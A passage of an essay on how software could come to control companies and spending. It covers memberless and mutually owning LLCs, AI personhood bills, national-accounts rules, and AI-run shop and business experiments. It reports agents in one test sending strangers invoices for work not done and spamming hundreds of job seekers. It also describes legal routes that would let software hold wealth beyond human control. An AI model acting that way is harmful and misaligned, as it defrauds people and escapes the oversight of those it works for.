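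The lawyer Matt Scherer objects to the fourth step. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that a company without members is no longer an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. Bayern replies that definitions do not override a statute's working rules, and that New York's own rules sometimes let an LLC survive for a time after its last member has gone. Virginia allows people to form an LLC without members and sets no default deadline for finding one. A model statute that many states have drawn on dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern reads it as letting the operating agreement change that period. Even a dissolved company still exists while someone winds up its affairs, which can take years.

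Bayern has the stronger argument about definitions, but his position is weaker on legislative purpose. Legislators allowed memberless LLCs so that lawyers could keep ready-made companies "on the shelf" for future clients, and a court could decide that the rules cover only that use.

Bayern doubts that a court would have a good reason to intervene. Suppose a robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company and sue. The neighbours have suffered no obvious harm, and undoing the sale might be unfair to everyone involved. Courts might be more willing to intervene if the company had bought a region's farmland, but by then it would have made many transactions that were hard to reverse.

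The law professor Lynn LoPucki objected to the consequences, writing that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting Bayern's premises. Bayern leaves the benefits and dangers for another time, but notes that a state could still regulate, sue or dissolve such a company, and that legislatures could repeal the statutes. These remedies may be slow to work because operating agreements are usually private, so officials might not know which companies had no members. One permissive state is also enough for such companies to exist, because American states generally let a company's home state govern its internal affairs.

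### Companies that own each other

If a court did insist that an LLC have members, another of Bayern's techniques could provide them. The founder creates LLCs A and B, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. The two companies then own each other, with no human owner.

Corporate law restricts circular ownership more than LLC law does. Under Delaware's statute, if one corporation holds a majority of the votes in another, the second cannot vote any shares it owns in the first. This stops directors from using the company's money to buy votes that keep them in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. The Delaware rule removes the votes but does not cancel the shares. If two corporations owned each other completely, neither could vote its shares, and there would be no other shareholders to elect directors.

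When the circle of ownership is incomplete, people can lose control long before they lose their claim to income. Suppose A and B are LLCs that each earn 10 a year from their machines. Each owns 90 percent of the other, and people own the remaining 10 percent of both. If the companies pay out everything they receive, each pays 100 a year, with 90 going to the other company and 10 to people. People get 20 altogether, which is all that the machines earned. Pueyo notes that payments between firms cancel out, as the two payments of 90 do here.

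By this measure people still own 100 percent, and their share would drop to zero only when the companies bought the last tenth. But if votes are proportional to ownership, A and B can outvote the human members and pay out nothing. The human members' claim to income would then be worth only what a court was willing to make the companies pay.

### New laws on AI personhood

Since 2022, legislators in 12 US states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers. Four have become law, in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023), Utah (2024) and Tennessee (2026). AI was a minor part of Idaho's bill, which came before ChatGPT and also covered animals, objects and features of the environment. AI systems had no legal rights before these laws, so the laws mainly stop judges from recognising any.

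The laws do not address whether a company, which is already a legal person, may be controlled by software. Tennessee's, for example, passed the state's House by 93 votes to 2 and, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026), excludes AI from the legal meanings of "human being", "life" and "natural person". A company is not a natural person either, so this wording does not affect Bayern's technique.

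Several other bills go further or are still pending:

- Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in the 2025–26 session, would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from legal personhood.
- Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would exclude AI from the definition of a person for all purposes under state law.
- Missouri's Senate Bill 859 would stop AI from holding title to land, intellectual property or digital assets and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, as reported by Didonna (2026), in *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*.
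- A planned Kentucky bill would confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anyone from criminal liability, according to James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

The Missouri Senate bill comes closest to closing the gap, but it might not cover Bayern's arrangement, in which the LLC holds title to the property and the software holds no office. The software only produces decisions that a contract requires the company to follow.

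Such a bill can fail even after one chamber passes it by a large majority. Oklahoma's House approved one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but BillTrack50's *HB3546* (2026) lists it as dead by mid-May. A later legislature can repeal the bills that do become law, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) overstates its objection that these laws settle the question of personhood permanently. AI Frontiers is right, though, that repeal can be difficult.

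The main practical argument for letting AI systems own property is that an agent with something to lose might obey the law. A court could fine it or cut off its computing power, and these penalties could deter it even if it felt nothing. The main argument against is that a capable AI could use the same rights to build up wealth and power at everyone else's expense. Both may be right, because an AI could reinvest whatever a court could seize from it. Under Sharma's theorem, even a modest fund set aside to pay damages would eventually outgrow human wealth if nobody limited it and the AI spent less than people did.

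### Owning a firm without running it

People could also keep every share and still lose control over what firms do. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna decides on stock and prices and hires the staff at Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco. Luna can't own the shop, but it decides what the shop buys from day to day unless the owners step in.

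Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, may give this arrangement its own legal form. In 2025 its legislature asked for a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under special rules. The Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) reported that a subcommittee was designing one to test AI agents in corporate governance. Government Technology reported that Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the commission an agent could be used to raise money or buy companies, but probably not to start an LLC, because the existing process has too many "human touches". Bayern's technique avoids this obstacle by starting with a human founder.

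The resulting draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create an "artificial intelligence company" with an AI agent as its legally recognised manager. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, wrote that the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued. Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business*, reported that it would still need one human. The draft is therefore mainly about control and would not by itself create wealth that no person owned.

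Supporters of the plan argued in Fortune (2026) that a legal form would make an agent's conduct traceable and give injured people an entity to claim damages from. However, Quinn notes that the draft would exempt many of the records these companies give regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law, which would make the companies harder for the public to trace. In October 2026 James Comer, chair of the US House oversight committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the bill, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November.

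In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) see the plan as a step towards corporations made up only of machines. They think almost any right granted to AI would lead to others that disempower people, and they want the law to require that natural persons control AI systems. The legal definition of control matters, because a person named on the register may have very little control in practice.

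Bayern shows how little control owners can have with an imaginary LLC that has 1,000 members, most of them strangers. Its operating agreement lets software run the business and requires 990 members to agree before anything changes. The founder then pays 20 members to promise always to vote no, so at most 980 can ever agree. All the members are people, but they cannot stop anything the company does. Ordinary investors can be in a similar but milder position, since a company may sell them shares that pay dividends but carry no votes.

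Control can also pass to machines with the owner's consent. *How to Count AIs* predicts that human owners will be reluctant to let the agent that runs their company use its assets for the agent's own goals. But if the company did well, the owner might rationally pay the agent a salary by letting it use some of those assets as it liked. If the agent used its salary to buy more machines and could keep using whatever they earned, it would effectively have a growing fortune, though the company's books would still show all of it as the owner's.

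## How national accounts would record production by and for machines

National accounts, like a company's books, might not show how much spending machine agents control, because government statisticians classify spending by who does it and have no category for machines.

Most countries follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for calculating GDP. According to the United Nations, the 2025 edition keeps the 2008 edition's basic framework and adds guidance on newer subjects such as digital products.

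### Who can be a final consumer

In the SNA, an economy consists of "institutional units", which can own assets, take on debts and trade in their own right. The United Nations' *Chapter 1*, the draft introduction to the 2025 edition, classifies these units as either households or legal entities, such as companies, charities and governments.

The United Nations' *Chapter 10* counts only households, governments, charities and central banks as final consumers. It includes central banks because they provide services to everyone. Other companies have no final consumption. When they buy food or electricity, statisticians record the purchase as intermediate consumption or as part of their employees' pay.

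A company run by software would come under the same rule. If one of Bayern's memberless LLCs bought electricity to run the program that controls it, statisticians would record the electricity as an input to production. They would record the company's remaining income as saving, even if the program did not plan to invest it. Even an AI that spent its wealth on proving theorems for their own sake would not count as a consumer. The computing would be an input, and the theorems might count as investment in research if they brought the company an economic benefit.

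Machines' use of resources can also be recorded as human consumption. If a family owns a robot that cooks, the electricity it uses is part of the family's final consumption, just as cleaning materials are now. The cooking does not count as production, because the SNA leaves out unpaid services within a household. If a company owned the robot and sold the family meals, the electricity would be an input to the company's production, and the family's consumption would be the meals.

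Machines that belonged to nobody might drop out of the accounts. An activity counts as production only if an institutional unit controls it and owns the result. The growth of farmed fish counts, for example, but the growth of wild fish in the open sea does not unless international quotas apply. By the same rule, robots that multiplied without a legal owner would add nothing to GDP. If machines escaped everyone's control, GDP could fall even as they produced more than ever. Statisticians might avoid this by treating the robots as a separate institutional unit, since another draft chapter from the United Nations accepts entities that either the law or society recognises.

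### What counts as investment

Machines, buildings and software count as fixed assets only if producers use them repeatedly for more than a year. The United Nations' *Chapter 11* explains that durability is not enough, since coal keeps for a very long time but a furnace can burn it only once. Stored coal or steel counts as inventory, and an increase in inventories is also a form of investment.

These rules divide what Korinek calls machine absorption into intermediate consumption, such as electricity and ordinary repairs, and investment, such as major improvements and new machines. The rules for people are different, most noticeably for training. A student's university course is final consumption, and a course that a company gives its staff is intermediate consumption. But a company that trains an AI model for use over several years is investing, because AI counts as software.

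The United Nations' *Chapter 22* applies the one-year rule to other digital products:

- **Computing:** Renting computing power from a cloud company is mostly intermediate consumption, while building a data centre is investment. A user with a long-term contract for a particular server counts as its economic owner if the user bears the operating risk.
- **Software:** A licence for more than a year is an asset, and a shorter one is usually an input.
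- **Data:** Data that a company will use for more than a year are an asset, which statisticians usually value at the cost of producing them. Records of people's recent browsing, which advertisers use up quickly, are an input.

Whether an AI company rents or buys its servers affects which company is recorded as investing, but not total investment, since someone has to buy each server. In the United States, this investment has gone largely into data centres, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes as the backbone of the AI industry.

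The new edition encourages countries to report AI separately within software. But a robot with built-in AI still counts as equipment, so the separate figure would leave out much of the AI in an automated factory. AI also complicates depreciation, because some programs improve with use, whereas most equipment gets worse.

### The robot economy's accounts

The robot and steel economy shows how much can depend on the one-year rule. If steel is priced at 1 per tonne and robots at 1.2 each, the economy starts the year with 100 robots and 120 tonnes of steel, worth 240 in total, and ends it with 120 robots and 144 tonnes, worth 288.

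Each robot wears out after a year's work, so it is on the borderline between an input and a capital good. The accounts look like this:

| | Robots as inputs | Robots as capital goods |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 288 | 288 |
| Inputs used up | 240 | 120 |
| GDP | 48 | 168 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 120 |
| Net product | 48 | 48 |
| Human consumption | 0 | 0 |

In the second column, only the steel counts as used up. Wear on the old robots appears separately, as depreciation. Measuring GDP by spending gives the same total of 168, made up of 144 spent on new robots and an increase of 24 in the stock of steel.

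If the robots lasted a few days longer, statisticians would treat them as in the second column instead of the first, and GDP would be three and a half times as large. GDP grows by 20 percent a year in both columns, so the treatment affects comparisons of size more than comparisons of growth.

Net product is 48 either way, so it is a better measure for this purpose. The United Nations' draft chapter on production says value added should be net because depreciation is a cost. Countries have focused on GDP mainly because depreciation is hard to estimate. The 2025 edition calls net measures "conceptually superior" and recommends that countries publish them alongside GDP. The difference between GDP and net product could be large in a fast-growing machine economy, which Binder expects to use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.

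The new net measure also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. Ore is free in the example. If it were scarce and the year's mining used up ore worth 10, GDP would still be 168, but net product would fall to 38.

### Testing the idea of ghost GDP

These accounts can also test the Citrini scenario's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in the statistics but does little for most people. Machines would not inflate GDP merely by reselling goods to one another at cost, however often they traded. Suppose the 120 tonnes of steel that the factories use first pass through ten trading agents, each of which resells the steel for what it paid. Total sales rise by 1,200, but GDP does not change because each trader's purchases equal its sales, so it adds no value.

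Repeated trading does not add to GDP by itself. If each trader kept a small mark-up, the factories would pay more for steel and lose what the traders gained. GDP could rise if the factories passed the cost on in the price of robots. Statisticians would then have to decide how much of the increase was inflation and how much was payment for a useful service, such as finding a buyer.

Investment adds to GDP even if no person ever benefits from it. In the second column, GDP is 168 and grows by 20 percent a year while people consume nothing. The SNA counts a machine as investment if a producer uses it for more than a year, and does not require the investment to lead to anything people want. GDP would therefore be the same whether or not the robots' owners planned to consume anything later.

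This is a limit on what GDP can measure rather than a mistake in calculating it. The United Nations notes that the statisticians who compile GDP routinely advise against using it as a direct measure of well-being. GDP can also understate living standards. For example, a free digital service enters GDP only through the advertising or other products that pay for it.

### Why real GDP can mislead about technology

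Real GDP, which leaves out changes in prices, has a deeper problem when the mix of goods changes. In Trammell (2026), *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the starting point is the usual formula for the growth of consumption:

real growth = sum of (each good's share of spending × growth in its quantity)

If people spend 20 percent of their money on a good, a 1 percent increase in its quantity adds 0.2 percent to real consumption. Weighting goods by their share of spending gives consistent results if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending the same way at every income. This condition does not hold in practice, since the rich spend a smaller share of their income on food than the poor do.

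In Trammell's example, an economy at first produces only food, and the quantity of food grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, and the number of performances grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend more and more of their money on music, so real growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Yet people have as much food as they would have had without the quartets, and music as well.

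If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further. It would then be lower than if nobody had ever invented the quartet, even though people would have exactly the same food. Real GDP therefore depends on an economy's history as well as on what it now produces.

Real GDP is still a good guide to which countries are richer today, or whether a country is richer than it was a century ago. Trammell argues that it is a poor guide to which of two possible futures would be better. In one of the essay's models, goods become free one after another, as digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* already have. People spend only on goods that are still scarce, so real GDP growth stays constant even though the supply of one good after another grows enormously.

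A similar shift could hide the effects of full automation. If robots could make everything, including more robots, and people's tastes fitted the standard formula, real GDP would grow at a rate that depends on how fast robots multiply and how much output the economy reinvests. Trammell argues that robots might eventually multiply extremely fast, since an octopus can reproduce 250,000-fold in a year. But he sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human contact, will permanently hold down real GDP growth. Overall, he sees about a one in two chance that growth will never exceed ten times its present rate.

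This problem does not arise in the robot loop, because robots and steel both grow by 20 percent a year and any set of weights gives the same growth rate. Real GDP is therefore easiest to interpret in an economy that makes nothing for people, and harder to interpret when machines and people buy different things from the same economy.

### Growth at people's prices and machines' prices

Korinek argued in 2018 that such an economy would seem to grow faster from the machines' side. The things people buy, such as child care and restaurant meals, take more human labour than the things machines use, such as chips, so their prices fall less. Suppose total income rises by 5 percent in a year and savers earn 4 percent interest. The prices people pay rise by 3 percent, while the prices machines pay fall by 15 percent:

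| | At people's prices | At machines' prices |
|---|---|---|
| Real growth of income | 2% | 24% |
| Real interest rate | 1% | 22% |

A fall of 15 percent is not extreme, since Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the US AI industry imply that each unit of computing capacity became about a fifth cheaper in both 2024 and 2025.

Official real GDP growth weights the two rates by each group's share of spending. If machines' purchases were a fifth of the total, growth would be about 6 percent. If their share later rose to four fifths, growth would be nearly 20 percent, even if people's consumption still rose by only 2 percent a year. In Trammell's examples, people control the spending, and growth slows as they turn to scarce goods. If machines controlled the spending, growth could speed up as they bought more of the goods whose output grew fastest. A sudden rise in real GDP growth could therefore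 mean that people were getting richer or that they were buying a smaller share of what the economy made.

### Indicators of separation

GDP cannot show whether production still serves people, so other measures would be needed. The table compares five of them in three versions of the robot economy, each with ten human inhabitants. In the first, people own everything and take a tenth of output. In the second, they own everything but reinvest all output for now. In the third, companies without human owners reinvest all output.

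| Indicator in the first year | People consume a tenth | People reinvest everything | Nobody owns the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human consumption per person | 2.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Human consumption as a share of net product | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Machine absorption as a share of output | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Human ownership share | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Growth in use of ore and energy | 8% | 20% | 20% |

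Only the ownership share distinguishes the second economy from the third, although people in the second could start consuming whenever they liked.

Human consumption per person is the most direct measure of whether production meets people's material needs. The United Nations' chapter on income recommends counting what households receive, including free schooling and health care from governments, as a better guide to living standards than what households spend. But an average doesn't show whether some people go hungry. The ten people in the first economy consume 28.8 in total, and if one of them took 20, the other nine would average less than 1. Average consumption can also rise for decades while people's share of ownership shrinks.

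The share of net product that people consume measures the link between production and human spending. It is more reliable than their share of GDP, which in the first economy is 60 percent if robots count as inputs and 17 percent if they count as capital goods. But a low share may just mean that people are saving for the future, and a high share does not show that they are well off, since it would be 100 percent in a poor country whose people consumed its entire net product.

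Machine absorption measures how much machines use, but not whether they produce for people or for other machines. A steelworks needs electricity whether its steel goes into wheelchairs or more steelworks. The data are also poor, because a company's electricity bill does not separate its servers from its office lights. Statisticians could do better by using the kind of input-output tables Binder uses and tracing how much of each industry's output ends up in something people consume. That would work for Kautsky's railways and shirts, but not for new machines, because nobody yet knows what they will make.

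The human ownership share is the measure most directly related to whether production still serves human purposes, but it would not show a loss of human control, such as when companies that mostly own each other refuse to pay their human members.

The SNA distinguishes an asset's legal owner from its economic owner, who takes the risks and can claim the benefits of using it. An economic owner has to be an institutional unit, and a program is not one unless it has a company of its own. Without a company, an agent that uses part of its owner's assets as it likes would not count as the economic owner of those assets, though it might play that role in practice.

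Physical resource use can be measured without relying on prices or on how statisticians classify robots. Trammell suggests energy consumption as a measure of how quickly civilisation is using up the resources available to it. Total energy use would not show what the energy was for, since a kilowatt-hour can heat a home or train a model. The measure would be more informative about human needs if governments also published how much energy households received and what they paid for it.

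To measure how well off people are, Trammell prefers an index he developed with the economist Chad Jones. It combines interest rates with the value of a statistical life, a measure of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. The index would be less sensitive than real GDP to the mix of goods, but it would not show who controlled production.

### Accounts of human flourishing

A broader proposal, published in August 2026, is to measure what production does for people's lives. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would keep GDP for questions such as how much tax a government can raise, and add four further accounts:

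- a profile of people's physical, emotional, financial, relational and spiritual well-being, along with the state of the planet
- a breakdown of who gains and loses, which also shows whether anyone has fallen below a minimum standard
- an "AI Conversion Account", which traces whether investment in AI leads to lasting improvements in people's lives
- a balance sheet of long-term risks and of resources such as health, knowledge, public trust and nature

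Gains in one area could not make up for falling below a minimum in another. If automation doubled average income but left a tenth of the population without enough food, the accounts would record a failure. Ruan also wants governments to track how widely people own AI-related capital and whether they can still make their own choices. The accounts could then show a loss of control that does not appear in consumption figures.

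The proposal has no formulas or trial figures yet, and some of what it covers, such as a society's capacity for shared awareness, may be impossible to measure well. Ruan accepts that governments and companies would try to game the indicators, and that experts or majorities could choose weights that suited them. Ruan suggests safeguards such as measuring independently, changing the indicators regularly, and publishing the separate results instead of a single score.

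The breakdown of gains and losses looks like the easiest part to start with, because the 2025 SNA already provides for adding figures on how income, consumption and wealth are distributed among households. The conversion account would be much harder, because statisticians would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without the investment. For owners who reinvest everything for 20 years, statisticians would also have to predict whether the owners, or the agents managing their robots, will stop reinvesting after that.

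## What machine trade and AI investment show so far

There is no economy of independent machines to study yet, but machines already do some trading. Companies have put AI agents in charge of shops, given them money to start businesses and let them bargain with one another. If people supplied the money, set the objective and used the output in any of these cases, the agents were acting on people's behalf, however many decisions they made.

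### Shops run by AI

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI in real businesses, had an AI agent run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. The agent, Claudius, was a modified version of Anthropic's Claude model. It lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply. Anthropic concluded that Claudius "made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully".

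Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. One of the most useful changes was an instruction to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

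Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive to enforce discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and granted about eight requests for leniency towards customers for every one it refused. Both agents used the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots. Neither objected to one contract until a staff member pointed out that it would break a 1958 US law against trading onion futures. Any plan that relies on AI agents to supervise similar agents could fail in the same way.

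People still had to approve every purchase, deliver the goods and stack the shelves. Anthropic and its staff provided the money, and the staff ate the snacks.

Andon Labs has since tested an agent in larger premises. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent based on Google's Gemini model. Mona had a budget of $21,000 and instructions to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. It arranged electricity, suppliers and a permit for outdoor seating, and hired baristas. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used.

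In about four weeks, the café took in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its budget, some of it on setup. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, running the AI cost at least as much as customers spent.

Luna, the agent at Andon Market in San Francisco, had even more freedom. According to blooloop's *Andon Market*, Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and let Luna do whatever it wanted with the space. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves. By September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) had relayed a report that the shop had no customers and was losing money fast.

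An ordinary owner might have closed both businesses by now. Andon Labs keeps them open to learn from them, so their survival isn't evidence that an agent can support itself.

### Fifteen businesses and twelve sales

A newer test removed most of the human help. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each thought up and ran five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, explains that each business started on 30 November with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and a web browser. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours and could not approach strangers for custom. All 15 businesses lost money:

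| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and interpreted the delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. Machine investors that held on to their money like this could cause the slump Kalecki described, even if each correctly predicted that spending would lose money.

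Together the businesses took in $826 and lost $2,742, so they must have spent about $3,570. They earned back 23 cents of each dollar, before counting the cost of running the models. A closed machine loop has to produce at least a dollar's worth of output for each dollar of inputs. But three days is a short time to recover startup costs, and Andon Labs thinks the models are getting close to running a profitable business. The customers were people with ordinary wants, such as families who needed funeral programmes the same day.

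Agents with fewer rules did worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They earned nothing and spent about $360 on real transactions, while running the models cost about $2,800. Almost every agent chose to be idle most of the time, one for more than 40 hours in a row.

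One agent sent strangers invoices for over $12,000 for work it had not done, and another collected the email addresses of about 780 job seekers and bombarded them with messages. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices, but if the recipients had paid, that agent would have had by far the highest revenue in either test without producing anything. Both agents pursued an objective people had given them, but used methods those people did not want, which is a small example of economic activity diverging from human purposes.

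The same kind of model does much better in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, GPT-6 Astra ran a simulated vending machine business for a year and finished with an average of about $15,500. The simulation supplies customers, whereas a real business has to find them. In the 15-business test, Claude turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4 percent for a typical business run by people. So far, agents have had more trouble attracting buyers than making something to sell.

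### Agents that bargain for people

Finding buyers is easier when everyone in the market has already agreed to trade. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each employee bargained on the company's messaging system. Each employee had a $100 budget. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without consulting anyone, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

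Anthropic also ran three versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either its best model at the time or a weaker one. For the same item, the better model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. The better model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

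People did not notice that the weaker model got them worse deals. They rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had tried both preferred the weaker model's. This supports Hadfield and Koh's concern about proxy consumers, since people could not correct a loss they were unaware of. One employee's agent bought a snowboard identical to one the employee already owned.

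In the deal that looks most like machine consumption, an agent bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 after an employee told it to buy itself a gift for under $5. But a person suggested the gift and paid for it, and the balls are now in Anthropic's office.

Markets with strangers may work less well. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* is a simulated market in which AI agents representing customers and businesses handle every stage of a purchase, starting with the search. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) reports that the best models could get customers close to the best possible results, but only when the search for businesses worked ideally. Results got much worse as the market grew. Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as making a better offer. If real agents shopped like this, firms would work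 on answering faster instead of on providing what customers wanted.

### Payments between machines

Agents also buy things from other software outside experiments. Some of these purchases go through x402, a system that lets software pay for online services automatically. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports counts of x402 payments on one network, Base, from Chainalysis, a company that analyses cryptocurrency transactions. The total rose from about 1,500 payments by mid-2025 to more than 138 million a little over a year later.

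Agents mostly buy computing power, current data from the web and tools for working with code. An agent stuck on a problem might pay a more capable model for help. A developer puts digital dollars into the agent's account, and the agent spends them without asking permission for each purchase.

More than 87 percent of the payments, about 120 million, were for less than 10 cents each, so together they came to less than $12 million. The other 18 million could be worth much more, but the count does not give their value.

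Payment counts also include developers' tests and transfers between two bots owned by the same speculator, so it is hard to know how many payments bought anything useful. Chainalysis has some evidence of regular use. The typical new account now makes its first payment 18 minutes after receiving money, down from 73 days in late 2025, and around 90 percent of qualifying active accounts receive more money within 30 days. That suggests developers are paying for continuing work, although a speculator might also keep refilling an account.

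These agents rely on the refills, so they do not support themselves from their earnings. Like the agents in Zhang and Shang's experiment, they can trade with one another only while someone outside keeps supplying them.

### Where the $36 billion "agent GDP" comes from

Larger figures for the machine economy usually measure something else. *Machine Economy Rising* (Yang, 2026), a report for the investment data company PitchBook, cites an estimate by the startup Forsy that global "agent GDP" was running at $36 billion a year in July 2026. According to Product Hunt's *Forsy*, the company captures records of how people's AI agents work and sells those records as data, so it benefits if the agent economy looks important.

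Forsy defines agent GDP as the value that agents add, after allowing for the contributions of people and other software and for the agents' running costs. For each country, it:

1. starts with the size of the economy
2. keeps only the work that can be done digitally
3. keeps only the tasks that agents are able to do
4. estimates how much of this work agents already do, from signs such as how many businesses have adopted them
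5. decides how much of the result to credit to the agent instead of the people and software around it

Errors in these steps multiply. If each of the last four steps gave a figure 50% too high, the final estimate would be about five times the true value.

The result is also hard to reconcile with other numbers in Yang's report. Forsy's country figures imply that agents typically produce $3 or $4 of value for each dollar they cost to run. Yang separately estimates that spending on the services agents run on could reach $80 billion to $100 billion in 2026. At Forsy's ratio, that spending would produce well over $100 billion of value after subtracting the cost. Either one of the estimates is badly wrong or they cover very different things.

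Even if the $36 billion were exact, it includes work that a person controls and an agent only speeds up or improves, so it would not measure an economy of machines. Yang also scored 40 agent products for autonomy, and they averaged 3.2 out of 5. They often got stuck when they lacked permission to do something or when a person had to make a payment.

Other writers use similar terms for different things. Noda (2026), in *Virtuals Protocol Is Building GDP for Machines*, puts the "agentic GDP" of agents on one cryptocurrency platform at $479 million. Korinek and McKelvey use "AI GDP" in their research on the output of the AI industry. None of these figures measures how much machines produce for their own use.

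### The AI building boom

Far more money goes into building AI than passes through agents' accounts. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported in August that AI-related developments could account for about a third of US growth. A small part of the economy can have this effect if it grows quickly enough. Citadel Securities put AI investment at 2 percent of GDP in February. If investment of that size rises by half in a year, it adds one percentage point to growth, which is a third of the total if the whole economy grows by 3 percent. Imported chips count as investment but are then subtracted as imports, so buying them adds little to American output.

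Companies have also promised to spend much more. The Next Web (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, reported Bloomberg's late-October total of more than $3 trillion for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. The total includes some unrelated items and leases that last up to 30 years, so it is not comparable to a single year's GDP.

Some of the money returns to the companies that invested it, because suppliers help finance their own customers. Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the money on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales and a $6 billion profit, but it has only got its own money back and is $4 billion short after making the chips. If the AI company never earns enough from its customers, the shares may be worth nothing, and the chip maker will have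 lost that $4 billion.

Arrangements like this make real demand harder to judge and can spread losses from one company to another. Reuters (2026) reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

AI investment is circular in money but not in goods. In the robot and steel economy, steel is made into robots that produce more steel. Most chips instead go into data centres that people and firms use to answer questions, write software and do other work. AI companies are a partial exception because they use their models to help develop new ones, but they still need people to build data centres and make chips, and outside customers or investors to pay for both.

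Investors expect those customers to come. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) describes the spending as a bet that agents will do work people do today. Li and Bye calculate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. These agents could work more hours than all the knowledge workers in the United States combined.

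That estimate covers how much work agents could supply, not whether anyone will buy it. Luxemburg's railway had the same problem, because a line can have more seats than passengers. Investors would stop building if they stopped expecting customers, whereas a closed machine loop could continue without any. For now, the boom is investment made ahead of human demand, and it depends on that demand arriving.

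### More code and a smaller share for workers

Software gives an early indication of how much extra machine work reaches people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan (2026) reports in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper estimate, programmers did more than twice as much coding for each release.

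Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs or served a company's own needs, and more releases may follow later. People also have to test new software before it is released, and users have limited time to try it. The finding is therefore not evidence that programmers have started to produce code for machines' benefit, but it does show why counting what agents do, such as lines of code or millions of tiny payments, is a poor way to measure what people get.

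People's pay is more directly relevant to the argument about human buyers. Employee pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times (2026) reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share is below half.

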